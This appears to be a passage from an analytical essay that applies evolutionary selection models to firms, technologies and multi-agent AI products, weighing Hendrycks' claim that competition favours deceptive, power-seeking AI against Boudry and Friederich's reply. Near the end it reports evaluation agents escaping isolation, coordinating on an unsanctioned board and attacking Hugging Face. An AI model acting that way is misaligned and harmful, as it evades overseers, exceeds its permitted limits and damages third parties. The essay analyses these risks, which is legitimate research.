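By contrast, fieldwork elsewhere by Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Gomila, reported in *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, covered two regions with many ethnic groups and did not support two predictions they regard as central: that the cultural group is the unit that evolves, and that selection makes cultures more uniform. The second prediction is a doubtful test where conformity and sanctions are strong, because these can preserve differences while selection continues.

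According to *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions*, a study of Maine's blueberry industry, more direct evidence would include differences between groups in a trait and in the outcomes that go with it, as well as a known way for the trait to spread between groups. Cooperation and the punishment of free-riders within a group are only suggestive, since other processes can produce both.

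By that standard, the New Guinea extinction rates show that groups were replaced often enough for selection to be possible, but not that any particular custom helped a group survive. The records are also too short to show this, since they cover only about 100 group-generations (a group-generation is one group observed for 25 years). To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, a study would need over 400 group-generations, split evenly between groups with and without the custom, if the custom halved the extinction rate from 18 to 9 per cent, and nearly 5,000 if it lowered the rate to 15 per cent.

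## Firms in industries with few competitors

Economists have much fuller records of firms than ethnographers have of New Guinea clans, including yearly size and output figures for tens of thousands of firms. They also have an older theory of selection to test. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets can select successful firms even if their managers choose at random.

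### Survivors need not have been wise

Alchian objected to the assumption that firms maximise profit. When outcomes are uncertain, a manager cannot know which action will be most profitable. To survive, a firm only has to avoid losses, and whether it does depends on how it compares with its actual rivals.

Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If the stations move to another road, stranded travellers there can set off again, and the pattern of travel changes although nobody has changed route.

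This works only with enough travellers. If there are 20 roads, the chance that at least one traveller is on the right road is 23 per cent with five travellers and practically 100 per cent with a thousand.

Alchian also described how selection among firms can shift an industry in a particular direction even if no firm changes. Suppose wages rise and no employer adjusts its workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average labour per unit of capital falls.

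Long survival is weak evidence of a good organisation, because it can result from chance. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian estimated that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and a dozen after a thousand years (the exact figures are nearer 80 and 8).

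We therefore need to know how many firms started before we can infer anything from a survivor's age. If bad luck closes 5 per cent of firms each year, about six in a thousand last a century. If only five firms had started, the chance that any of them lasted that long would be 3 per cent. But an industry with five firms today may have started with several hundred.

### Routines as inherited traits

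Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built formal models on similar lines from the 1970s. Their unit of inheritance is the routine, a way of doing something that a firm follows mostly out of habit.

*Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) describes three kinds of routine. Operating routines, including technologies, determine what a firm produces and how. Investment routines determine how much the firm expands or contracts in response to its profits. Search routines determine how it looks for better methods, through its own research or by studying competitors.

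In each round of the models, firms produce with their current routines and the market sets prices, which determine profits. Profitable firms then invest and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink. Finally, firms search for new methods, which they find partly by chance, and decide whether to adopt them. A routine can become more common because the firms that use it grow or because other firms copy it.

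Nelson points out two differences from biology. Firms have no natural size or lifespan, so we have to consider the size of the firms that use a routine as well as their number. Firms can also replace their routines, whereas animals are stuck with their genes.

### How strongly markets select

Economists measure selection by dividing the growth of an industry's average productivity, weighted by each firm's share of the industry, into parts. The within-firm part is the improvement that would have occurred if shares had stayed the same. The between-firm part is the effect of shares moving towards more or less productive firms. Another part comes from firms entering and leaving the industry.

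| Firm | Share, first year | Share, second year | Productivity, first year | Productivity, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 48% | 100 | 106 |
| B | 30% | 34% | 120 | 120 |
| C | 20% | 18% | 80 | 84 |

In this example the average rises from 102 to 106.8. Improvement within firms contributes 3.8 points and shifts in share contribute 1.2. The remaining −0.2 arises because the two firms that improved also lost share.

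The between-firm part is the selection term of the Price equation, with firms weighted by their shares, so it includes luck.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, used the same method to study 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. Improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts in share between firms did, and it was larger among large firms. Some earlier studies of Britain and Canada found that share moved, on balance, towards less productive firms. Dosi and colleagues left out firms with fewer than 20 employees and could not tell true entry and exit from gaps in the data, so their results mainly describe established firms.

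Studies differ on how much entry and exit contribute to selection. Bellone, Musso and colleagues found that they contributed little in French manufacturing during the 1990s, where selection worked mainly through shifts in market share among existing firms. Successful entrants were more productive and profitable than incumbents but did not easily reach their size.

Productivity figures based on revenue can make selection look weaker than it is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tended to charge less. For example, a plant that makes 120 units per worker and sells them at 8 each earns 960 per worker, while a plant that makes 100 and sells them at 10 earns 1,000. Revenue mixes efficiency with demand, and because the two have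 opposing effects in the data, earlier studies understated how much each affects survival.

A more direct test is whether fitter firms grow faster. In data on Italian and French firms, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues found that relative productivity explained only about 3 to 5 per cent of the variance in growth. Their method ignored each firm's average productivity over the period, which could have hidden some selection. Dosi and colleagues included this average in their four-country study and still found a weak relationship, although selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

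In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002 and used profit as the measure of fitness. Past profits had a positive effect on growth in sales and employment but a negative effect on growth in value added, so the result depends on how growth is measured.

A weak relationship between productivity and growth can still move the average productivity of an industry with many firms. Suppose productivity explains 4 per cent of the variance in growth, and growth rates have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, about the figure for the French firms in the four-country study. Selection then moves average productivity by 0.04 standard deviations a year. Among 1,000 firms of similar size, that is six times the typical shift due to luck in the first year. Among five such firms, luck typically moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations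 a year, and selection takes 25 years to reach twice the accumulated effect of luck.

This calculation treats as luck all growth that productivity does not explain. Bottazzi and colleagues found that unmeasured, lasting differences between firms explained much more of growth than productivity did. But a short record exaggerates such differences, because even if growth were entirely random, differences between firms' seven-year averages would account for about a seventh of the variance.

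### Leaders that arise by chance

The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size. This rule, known as Gibrat's law, is only an approximation, since in some countries small firms' growth is more variable. In the law's simplest form, each year's growth is also independent of the last.

Under that version of the law, one of a group of identical firms can become dominant by chance. Suppose five identical firms have growth rates with a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year. After 25 years, their shares would typically be about 47, 24, 15, 9 and 5 per cent, and the market-share number would have fallen from 5 to 3.2.

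Denrell (2004), in *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, showed that chance can also produce lasting differences in profit. In his model, firms choose how much to produce, total output determines the price, and each firm's costs follow a random walk. A firm whose costs fall by chance keeps that advantage until later random changes reverse it, so its profits can stay high for years.

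Luck evens out more slowly than most people expect. Suppose two identical firms start with equal costs, and each year the cost gap moves one step at random in favour of one firm or the other. Over 20 years, there is a 35 per cent chance that one of them is never behind. The chance that each leads for ten years is only 6 per cent. In about two thirds of cases, one firm leads for at least 16 of the 20 years.

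Denrell concluded that persistent profits are not necessarily strong evidence that firms differed to begin with. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues more broadly that random variation should be taken seriously as an explanation of regularities among organisations. Neither argument shows that a particular leader was lucky. One check is whether the leader's advantage tends to keep growing. In a simple random walk, the leader is as likely to lose ground next year as to gain it, however long it has been ahead.

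### Early accidents and increasing returns

A lead can also make further gains more likely. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out the first version of a model that became widely known after its publication in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Each buyer chooses whichever technology gives them the greater benefit at that moment and keeps it.

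A technology has increasing returns if each adoption makes it more valuable to later buyers, for example because its makers learn from experience. Suppose buyers get 10 from their preferred technology and 7.5 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of the one they choose. A type S buyer, who prefers B, will choose A once A is at least three adopters ahead, and a type R buyer, who prefers A, will choose B once B is at least three ahead. Here is one possible run.

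| Buyer | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | S | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | R | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

The eighth buyer would have preferred B if no one had bought yet, but takes A because so many others have. Every later buyer also takes A, so the market has locked in.

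Only the order of arrival is random. If three buyers of type R come first and three of type S follow, all six take A. If they arrive in the reverse order, all six take B. Before lock-in, the lead follows a random walk. It starts at zero and takes nine buyers on average to reach three in either direction, and each technology has an even chance of winning. Once A is two ahead, its chance of winning is 83 per cent.

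If returns are constant, buyers always take the technology they naturally prefer, so early accidents average out. A's share is typically within 5 percentage points of one half after 100 buyers and within half a point after 10,000. With increasing returns, a chance lead among the first few buyers makes the leading technology more valuable, which then determines later choices, so even millions of later buyers don't reverse the lead. Drift explains only the initial lead, though the final outcome depends on it.

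The stronger the feedback, the more early accidents matter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives the formula for unequal numbers of buyers. If 51 per cent of buyers naturally prefer A and lock-in requires a lead of three, A wins only 53 per cent of the time. If each adopter adds 0.01 instead of 1, lock-in requires a lead of 251, and A is almost certain to win because the slower feedback gives the small majority time to affect the outcome.

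The technology that wins a market may not be the better one. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 8 and gains 2. If all buyers are alike, everyone chooses A, and the tenth buyer gets 19. If everyone had chosen B, the tenth would have got 26. Chance plays no part in this example, so a poor outcome is not in itself evidence that chance caused it.

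Arthur suggested that petrol cars gained a decisive advantage over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. His argument depends on engineering estimates of how good steam cars could have become with equal development, which he treated with caution. He also noted that technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

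### Three to six firms

In an industry with few firms, failures are too rare to reveal much about selection. If each of four firms has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, one fails about every five years. Suppose two of the four use a certain routine and the two that don't both fail. Two random failures would produce this pattern one time in six. Even with six firms, three of them using the routine, three random failures would eliminate all the firms without it one time in 20.

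Mergers make records of firm survival harder to interpret. A firm may disappear because it was failing or because its routines were so good that a rival bought the firm to get them. Treating every merger as the death of one firm would often get the direction of selection wrong.

Shared suppliers can cause changes in market share that look like selection. Suppose three firms with few layers of management buy a component from one supplier, while two firms with many layers buy it from another. If the second supplier has a fire, the firms with few layers gain share for reasons unrelated to management. Because there are only two suppliers, the five firms provide only one independent comparison. A disruption that affects all five equally does not cause this problem, because it leaves their relative positions unchanged.

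Firms can also influence selection before it happens. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that nobody controlled the technologies' prices and that buyers did not wait. If one firm had sold B, it could have kept the table's eighth buyer with a discount of just over 0.5. Once A was 13 adopters ahead, the discount would have had to exceed 10.5. A firm that understands lock-in has good reason to spend heavily early, so the winner may be the firm with the most money or patience rather than the best routine or the best luck.

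A large firm can use profits from one product to keep another on the market, so the second product's survival is weak evidence of its own fitness. A firm can also copy a rival's promising routine before losing many customers to that rival. Selection between the two firms then stays weak even though the routine matters a great deal.

### Directional change without selection among firms

A firm can change in a consistent direction without any rival growing, shrinking or failing. Suppose five firms each cut their costs by 5 per cent a year and keep the same shares. Costs fall by 40 per cent in ten years, but the selection term in the Price equation is zero throughout. Managers chose the direction, perhaps because they expect to lose customers if they do not keep up. This can happen even when there are few firms, because adaptation does not require one firm to replace another.

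The large within-firm contribution in the productivity studies supports this account, but selection may still occur inside firms. Nelson notes that in his models with Winter, firms choose among the new techniques they generate as well as those they find at competitors. A firm that tries 50 ways of scheduling production and keeps the best has selected among schedules, even if it has only four rivals.

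Alchian doubted that trial and error could reliably lead a firm to the best methods. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper that can climb to the top of one rock in a mound but may have to go down before it can go higher. In a changing environment, the firm also can't tell whether a new method or new conditions improved its results. Running two methods side by side in similar factories largely solves that problem, but the firm may still have to accept worse results before it can reach better ones.

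The within-firm part of the decomposition also includes copying. Suppose one of five firms invents a better method of controlling stock, and the other four adopt it over ten years while shares stay constant. The whole gain appears as improvement within firms, although the method has spread from one firm to five. Five firms that each devised their own method could produce the same figures. Data on productivity and market share can't distinguish the two histories because they don't record where each firm got the idea.

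## Frontier multi-agent products: competitors and generations counted

A few AI developers sell products in which one request starts a team of agents. The teams are short-lived. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the directory listing a team's members disappears when the session ends. The team's design lasts longer, and developers revise it from one version to the next. The collectives to count at this scale are therefore products, each with its own way of organising a team, however many teams are running.

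### Products on sale by autumn 2026

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one of the earliest such products, the Research feature of the Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five subagents, each handling part of the task. The subagents search in parallel and report back to the lead agent, and another agent then adds citations.

Members have more independence in Claude Code's agent teams, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the lead puts tasks on a shared list, and teammates can claim tasks themselves and message one another directly. In autumn 2026 Anthropic still called the feature experimental and kept it off by default.

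Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, introduced Agent Swarm in January 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, a central agent (the orchestrator) invents roles for up to 100 subagents for each task. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* records an increase in this limit to 300 in April with Kimi K2.6, and a later move to Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis dates to 27 July.

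xAI launched Grok 4.20 in February with four agents that debate before they answer, as Intelligibberish's *Grok 4.20 Turns AI Into a Debate Team* (2026) reported. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a version for software developers with either 4 or 16 agents, one of which leads and writes the final answer.

OpenAI built its teams of agents into Codex, its programming agent. *Your Robot Dev Team* describes an early preview in which agents wrote code, ran tests and fixed bugs in parallel. In January, Times of AI (2026) reported that a primary agent could start and manage specialised subagents, and in March ScatterAI (2026) reported that subagent support was live. By July, *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026) described a setting called Ultra, in which the GPT-5.6 Sol model starts subagents on its own initiative. An example in OpenAI's September documentation uses GPT-6 Astra as the main agent.

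| Product | First release | How the team works | Later versions | Last confirmed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Research | By June 2025 | Lead agent; subagents report back | Gradual updates | June 2025 |
| Codex | Preview before 2026 | Main agent manages subagents | January, March, July, September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Agent Swarm | 27 January 2026 | Orchestrator invents up to 300 roles | K2.6 (April), K3 (by August) | August 2026 |
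| Claude Code agent teams | February 2026 | Lead, shared task list, direct messages | Frequent software updates | Autumn 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 17 February 2026 | 4 or 16 agents discuss; leader answers | Developer beta (March), then stable version | Autumn 2026 |

Google's Gemini-based coding tools also compete with Codex, and a team product from Google would bring the count to six. Counting developers rather than products gives four, because Anthropic has two of the five entries. The calculations below therefore use a range of four to ten competitors.

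Every product in the table has a lead agent. Selection can't act on a trait that all competitors share, so we can't infer from the products' relative success whether having a leader helps. The products do differ in size and in whether members talk to each other. At launch, for example, Moonshot's subagents could not yet communicate directly, though the company planned to let them.

### Two ways to count generations

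A generation can mean any release that replaces an earlier version, or only a release that changes how the team works.

| Product | All releases since the first | Changes to team organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code agent teams | More than 100, by version number | 0 or 1 |
| Codex | 4 | 2 |
| Agent Swarm | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 2 | 0 or 1 |

Anthropic's Research feature is missing from the table because the company moves users gradually from old versions to new ones, which leaves no obvious releases to count.

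Codex has had two organisational changes. Its subagents form a hierarchy, and Ultra delegates work without being asked. *OpenAI Astra and the Multi-Agent Horizon* (2026), which appeared before Astra's release, predicted that Astra's teams would stay coordinated across several sessions. That would be a third change if the prediction proved correct.

The change counted for Agent Swarm is the larger team in K2.6. Verdent reports that the underlying model kept K2.5's architecture and improved through further training, some of it in coordinating the swarm. It is unclear whether Grok's 16-agent option was new in March. Vercel describes the same orchestration in the developer beta and the stable version, so the stable version counts as a new release but not as a new way of organising the agents.

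Claude Code has by far the highest count. Anthropic's documentation mentions changes in versions 2.1.186 and 2.1.296, which are 110 version numbers apart. Most of the changes that affect teams are to details, such as which AI model a teammate uses. A possible exception is that once a user has enabled the teams feature, any subagent that Claude names becomes a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one.

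The response-to-drift ratio assumes that products compete in each generation to leave successors. An update replaces only the previous version of the same product, so these updates don't count as a hundred rounds of selection. A realistic estimate is about one generation so far if we count changes in organisation, and two to four if we count major releases.

Codex and Claude Code show some sign of moving in a common direction, since both now form teams with less instruction from the user. But better base models would make any developer more willing to delegate, and one or two generational steps per product are too few to test for a trend.

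### Market shares and successors

Usage figures for team products are scarce. Enterprise DNA lists 91.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in a day for Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. The figure excludes people who use Grok directly, and it can't be converted into a share of total usage without comparable totals for the other products. Company revenue would be a poor substitute because it includes sales of chatbots and of agents that work alone.

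With five products, the market-share number is 5 if their shares are equal, 3.2 if one product has half the market and the others split the rest equally, and about 2 if the leader has 70 per cent. Better data would probably give a figure between about 2 and 5.

N_e depends on how many successors each product leaves, which none of these figures measures. The four products in the generation table all had an active version in August 2026 or later. If each version descends only from the previous version of the same product, there has been no drift or selection among the products, even if their shares have changed. If three of five developers instead adopted the design of a fourth, and the fifth kept its own, N_e would fall to 1.7 even with all five products still on sale.

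At least one writer has claimed such copying. In *How to Install and Use Claude Code Agent Teams (Complete Guide)*, tomcrawshaw01 (2026) wrote that users of OpenClaw, another agent tool, were coordinating teams of Claude Code sessions before Anthropic built the feature in. At most, this shows that OpenClaw users came first. Anthropic had described its own system of a lead agent and subagents eight months earlier, so agent teams may descend from that system, from OpenClaw, or from both.

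The release dates also make it unlikely that simple copying explains the whole group. OpenAI, Moonshot, Anthropic and xAI all released or expanded team features between 22 January and 17 February 2026, and 26 days is very little time to see a rival's product, copy it and launch. It is more likely that the companies worked from the same published ideas and that their models had recently become good enough to support these features. If so, the products are less independent than a count of companies suggests, but no single product is the source of the others.

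### How strong selection would have to be

The table applies the Moran formula and the response-to-drift ratio to these counts. The calculations assume that successors inherit half of the variation among products (h² = 0.5) and that new designs keep appearing. The low row has four developers and one change in organisation. The middle row has five products and six generations, which is more major releases than any of these products has had so far. The high row has ten products and twelve generations, which would take about two and a half years at the pace of Codex's releases in 2026.

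| Assumptions | Chance that a neutral variant takes over | Chance for a variant 10% better | Response/drift when i = 0.2 | i needed for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: N = 4, t = 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle: N = 5, t = 6 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| High: N = 10, t = 12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.26 |

A selection differential (i) of 0.5 is large for a market. Suppose two of the five products let team members message each other. For i to reach 0.5, those two would have to average 1.6 successors each per generation and the other three 0.6. If the number of successors otherwise varies about as much as it would under random drawing, that one feature would account for a third of the variance in successors.

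Under the low assumptions, a ratio of 2 is practically impossible. With four products, i reaches 1.4 only if a single product supplies all four successors, and one such sweep could easily be luck. Under the high assumptions, a ratio of 2 requires the trait to explain only about 7 per cent of the variance in successors in each generation.

### Does team organisation decide which products succeed?

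Even a perfect record of these products could easily mislead. If luck alone assigns success, the correlation between success and an unrelated trait averages zero, with a standard deviation of

1/√(N − 1)

Across five products, the correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard deviation of 0.5. Chance alone will produce a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction about four times in ten, and only a correlation of about 0.88 would pass the usual 5 per cent test. An analyst who checks ten unrelated features of team design has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes by chance.

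Products with different features also differ in base model, price, distribution and computing power, any of which may explain a product's success. A regression with a constant and those four variables fits five products exactly, whatever the data, and leaves no variation for team organisation to explain.

The products reach users in different ways. Codex comes with several ChatGPT subscriptions (Fla, *OpenAI Codex now includes Subagent workflows and custom agent creation*), so many people have its subagents because they paid for ChatGPT. Claude Code users have to turn on agent teams. Moonshot offers Agent Swarm only to members on certain plans and charges more credits for it than for ordinary agent tasks.

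The products' base models also differ. The Decoder reported that Kimi K2.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on agent tasks but worse on software engineering tests. A customer choosing between Agent Swarm and Codex for programming might therefore decide on the base model alone, without comparing how the agent teams work.

The developers' own tests show that a team can outperform a single agent. In Anthropic's internal evaluation on research tasks, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Moonshot reports 33.3 per cent accuracy for a swarm and 15.9 per cent for a single agent.

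Computing power could explain much of this. Anthropic found that token use accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. The choice of model also mattered, as upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 brought a larger gain than doubling the token budget of the previous Sonnet.

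Organisation could still matter despite the 80 per cent figure. A single agent can take into account only as much text as fits in its context window. Dividing the work among agents with separate windows lets the system use more tokens, so organisation may improve performance by making extra computing power usable. To separate the effect of organisation from that of computing power, we would have to compare a team and a single agent with the same model and token budget.

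In swarm mode, K2.6 scored 7.9 points higher than K2.5 on BrowseComp. This gain doesn't quite isolate the effect of the swarm, because Moonshot trained the model further at the same time as it tripled the maximum team size, though Verdent treats it as the one public result that does. Comparing OpenAI's Ultra setting with other settings would have a similar problem, because OpenAI says Ultra combines unprompted delegation with the highest level of reasoning effort.

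The evidence for Grok is weaker still. xAI claimed 65 per cent fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but Editor J noted in *Grok 4.20 Launches with Multi-Agent Architecture, but Where's the Performance Leap?* that there were no official benchmarks and that gains seemed limited.

Comparisons within one product could be more informative. Anthropic's Claude Code offers subagents, agent teams and automated workflows with the same base models and distribution. If users kept dropping one arrangement for another, price and brand would be unlikely reasons. Researchers would still need to assign tasks at random, because Anthropic recommends teams for work that requires discussion and subagents for narrower jobs.

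### Exits, replacements and delays

A withdrawn product is evidence of selection on team organisation only if the organisation contributed to the withdrawal. Most of the exits on record in 2026 do not meet this condition.

In September, *xAI models* listed Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent as active alongside the newer Grok 4.5 and 4.6. It also listed seven retired models, none of them multi-agent. All seven were from earlier generations, and two single-agent versions of Grok 4.20 were still active, so age is enough to explain why the seven were retired and the multi-agent version was not. The list included no multi-agent version of Grok 4.5 or 4.6, so xAI had updated its base model twice without releasing a successor to the multi-agent product.

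Moonshot replaced earlier models with K2.6 and K3 in the same product, and kept the arrangement of an orchestrator with subagents each time. If these replacements were selection at all, they selected for a better base model, since no rival form of organisation was displaced.

Delays are harder to classify. Editor J reported that Grok 4.20 came out after several delays. A delay can reduce a product's success, because a developer that releases less often leaves fewer versions for others to copy. But we can't tell from the delays alone whether the team's design was at fault or xAI was short of computing power.

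When a developer shelves or suspends a model for safety reasons, this is selection on the base model if the model also misbehaves when it works alone, and selection on a collective trait if the fault appears only when agents work together. Claude Code, for example, automatically approves a teammate's plan without a review by the lead, although individual edits and commands still go through permission checks. Withdrawing it because bad plans were spreading through teams would be selection on a collective trait. A suspension due to an unrelated lawsuit or a power failure would be an accident. If the product then returned unchanged, the number of competing designs would stay the same, and only a lasting loss of customers would matter.

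### Is market competition natural selection?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among AI systems will work like natural selection. Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy or expand those that succeed.

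According to the argument, a company whose AI will break the law when it can avoid detection has more options than one whose AI never does. Systems that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off. Companies that refuse to use such systems will lose to those that accept them, so over many generations AI systems will become more deceptive and more inclined to seek power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and predicts an ecosystem of competing AIs that people may find hard to control.

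Hendrycks gives no minimum number of competitors. He argues that there will probably be many AI agents, and contrasts this with an optimistic story in which one trustworthy company dominates the market and its intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. In the Price equation, that story has only one collective, so there is no selection among collectives. Today's products fall between the two cases. They satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but two products that differed only in luck would too. This is because the conditions don't guarantee that selection has a consistent direction or that there are enough competitors for selection to overcome drift.

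His argument about time is stronger. He argues that the number of generations matters, rather than the number of years, and that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. The response-to-drift ratio also implies that more generations can make up for having few competitors if new variation keeps arising. But his billions refer to agents that copy and modify themselves, and product generations take much longer. At one release every two and a half months, there would be fewer than 400 in 80 years. Even so, five products with i = 0.2 would reach a ratio of about 6 in that time, so a modest but steady pressure could eventually determine the direction of change.

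His example of web browsers also shows how copying reduces the number of independent competitors. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favor of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft still competed, but its browser now descended largely from a rival's.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They deny that this makes selfish AI likely, because breeding dogs for obedience meets the same conditions. In their view, AI systems are domesticated, in that people decide which ones to copy, modify and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. The traits this selection favours depend on what people want, and people may want dangerous ones, as breeders of fighting dogs do.

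They add that engineers can redesign a system in large steps because they partly understand it. Companies also borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens.

Hendrycks would likely answer that competition forces developers to accept traits none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. They would also expect AI systems to develop the dangerous traits Hendrycks describes if those systems began to reproduce without human control and compete for resources.

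Boudry and Friederich set no minimum number of competitors, and their main conclusion doesn't need one, since a thousand domesticated products could be as obedient as five. The number of generations matters more, because of their argument about deception. An AI could hide selfish aims from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich argue that this would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up gradually over many generations without provoking a response. Products that have changed their team organisation once or twice have not had time for that.

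Their point about copying needs a qualification. If every developer adopts direct messages between agents because they work, selection has spread that feature, as it does when societies borrow customs one at a time. Directed design is a different problem, because developers who independently reach the same conclusion can change all the products in one direction without any selection among the products, as when firms each cut their own costs.

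### The best case for selection among five products

The case for directional selection is strongest when designs differ greatly. Anthropic reports that, early in development, a change to an agent's instructions might raise its success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. If a new design doubles a product's expected number of successors, it has a 52 per cent chance of taking over among five products. If developers reintroduce the design whenever it disappears, the chance that it takes over within three attempts is 89 per cent.

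Such repeated attempts are plausible because developers introduce variation deliberately, and frequent releases give good ideas many chances to spread. In a biological population of five, useful variation soon runs out, but a developer can add a feature at any time, including one that failed on an earlier model. Anthropic had agents test a faulty tool and rewrite its description. Later agents using the new description completed tasks in 40 per cent less time.

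Large gains in performance may still produce little selection among products. The biggest published gains are for teams over single agents, and all five products already use teams. These gains help explain why developers adopted teams, but they don't indicate which kind of team will win. A design that works twice as well won't have twice as many successors if every developer can afford to keep its own product going. Better performance leads to selection only if the weaker designs disappear or their developers copy the better ones. Developers can also do most of the selection before release, by trying many designs internally and selling only one.

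## Running copies and freely modified agents as a larger population

A few products may run thousands of teams at once, and people outside the frontier companies copy and alter agents in far greater variety. Counting these teams and altered agents individually could yield many more competitors, provided they differ in ways their successors inherit.

### What identical copies add

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. Suppose they were grouped into 6,000 teams of five, all with the same model weights and instructions. Some teams would still do better than others, because their tasks differ and language models choose their words partly at random. But copying the best team would give the same result as copying the worst. The heritability h² is zero, so the response to selection is zero however many teams there are.

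When the developer revises the instructions and starts all 6,000 new teams from the revised version, the teams have the same parent, and the effective number (N_e) is 1. If the developer instead runs three designs with 2,000 teams each, three designs compete.

Running many copies makes the choice between designs more accurate. Suppose one design succeeds on 52 per cent of tasks and another on 50 per cent. After 100 runs of each, the worse design will be ahead more than a third of the time. After 10,000 runs of each, it will be ahead about 0.2 per cent of the time. The copies reduce the effect of luck on the comparison, but there are still only two designs to choose from.

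Copies can become variants if they keep what they learn. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, subagents, skills and memory during a continuous run. If 6,000 teams each kept such revisions, they would soon differ, but they would form competing lineages only if new teams started from the revisions of particular earlier teams. If the developer pooled every team's lessons in one shared memory, all the new teams would again start from the same point.

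*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models reproduced themselves with heritable errors. In longer lineages, content under selection adapted, while neutral content drifted. Most mutations were lethal, and one lineage stopped evolving once it copied itself perfectly. The replicators were single models rather than collectives, but the last result also applies to identical teams, since they start out as perfect copies.

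### A large group without descendants

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack.

Agents that coordinate through one board are closer to a single collective with 1,200 members than to 1,200 competitors. That collective would become a parent only if a later group inherited its way of coordinating, perhaps by reading the board and organising itself in the same way. OpenAI contained the agents, and the collective has no known descendants.

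A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* described the agents' behaviour as functional self-preservation and replication. Even if that description is right, additional agents only make the group larger.

### Family trees of two million models

Anyone who downloads an open model can alter it and publish the result, which others can alter in turn. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced this descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They studied models rather than collectives, but the population is large and many of its members have a recorded parent.

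The platform's records often name the model that another was made from. Most of these derived models, called children, are fine-tunes (models trained further on new data), adapters (small sets of added weights) or compressed versions, and a few are merges of several models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 children. Only two of them had children of their own, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep.

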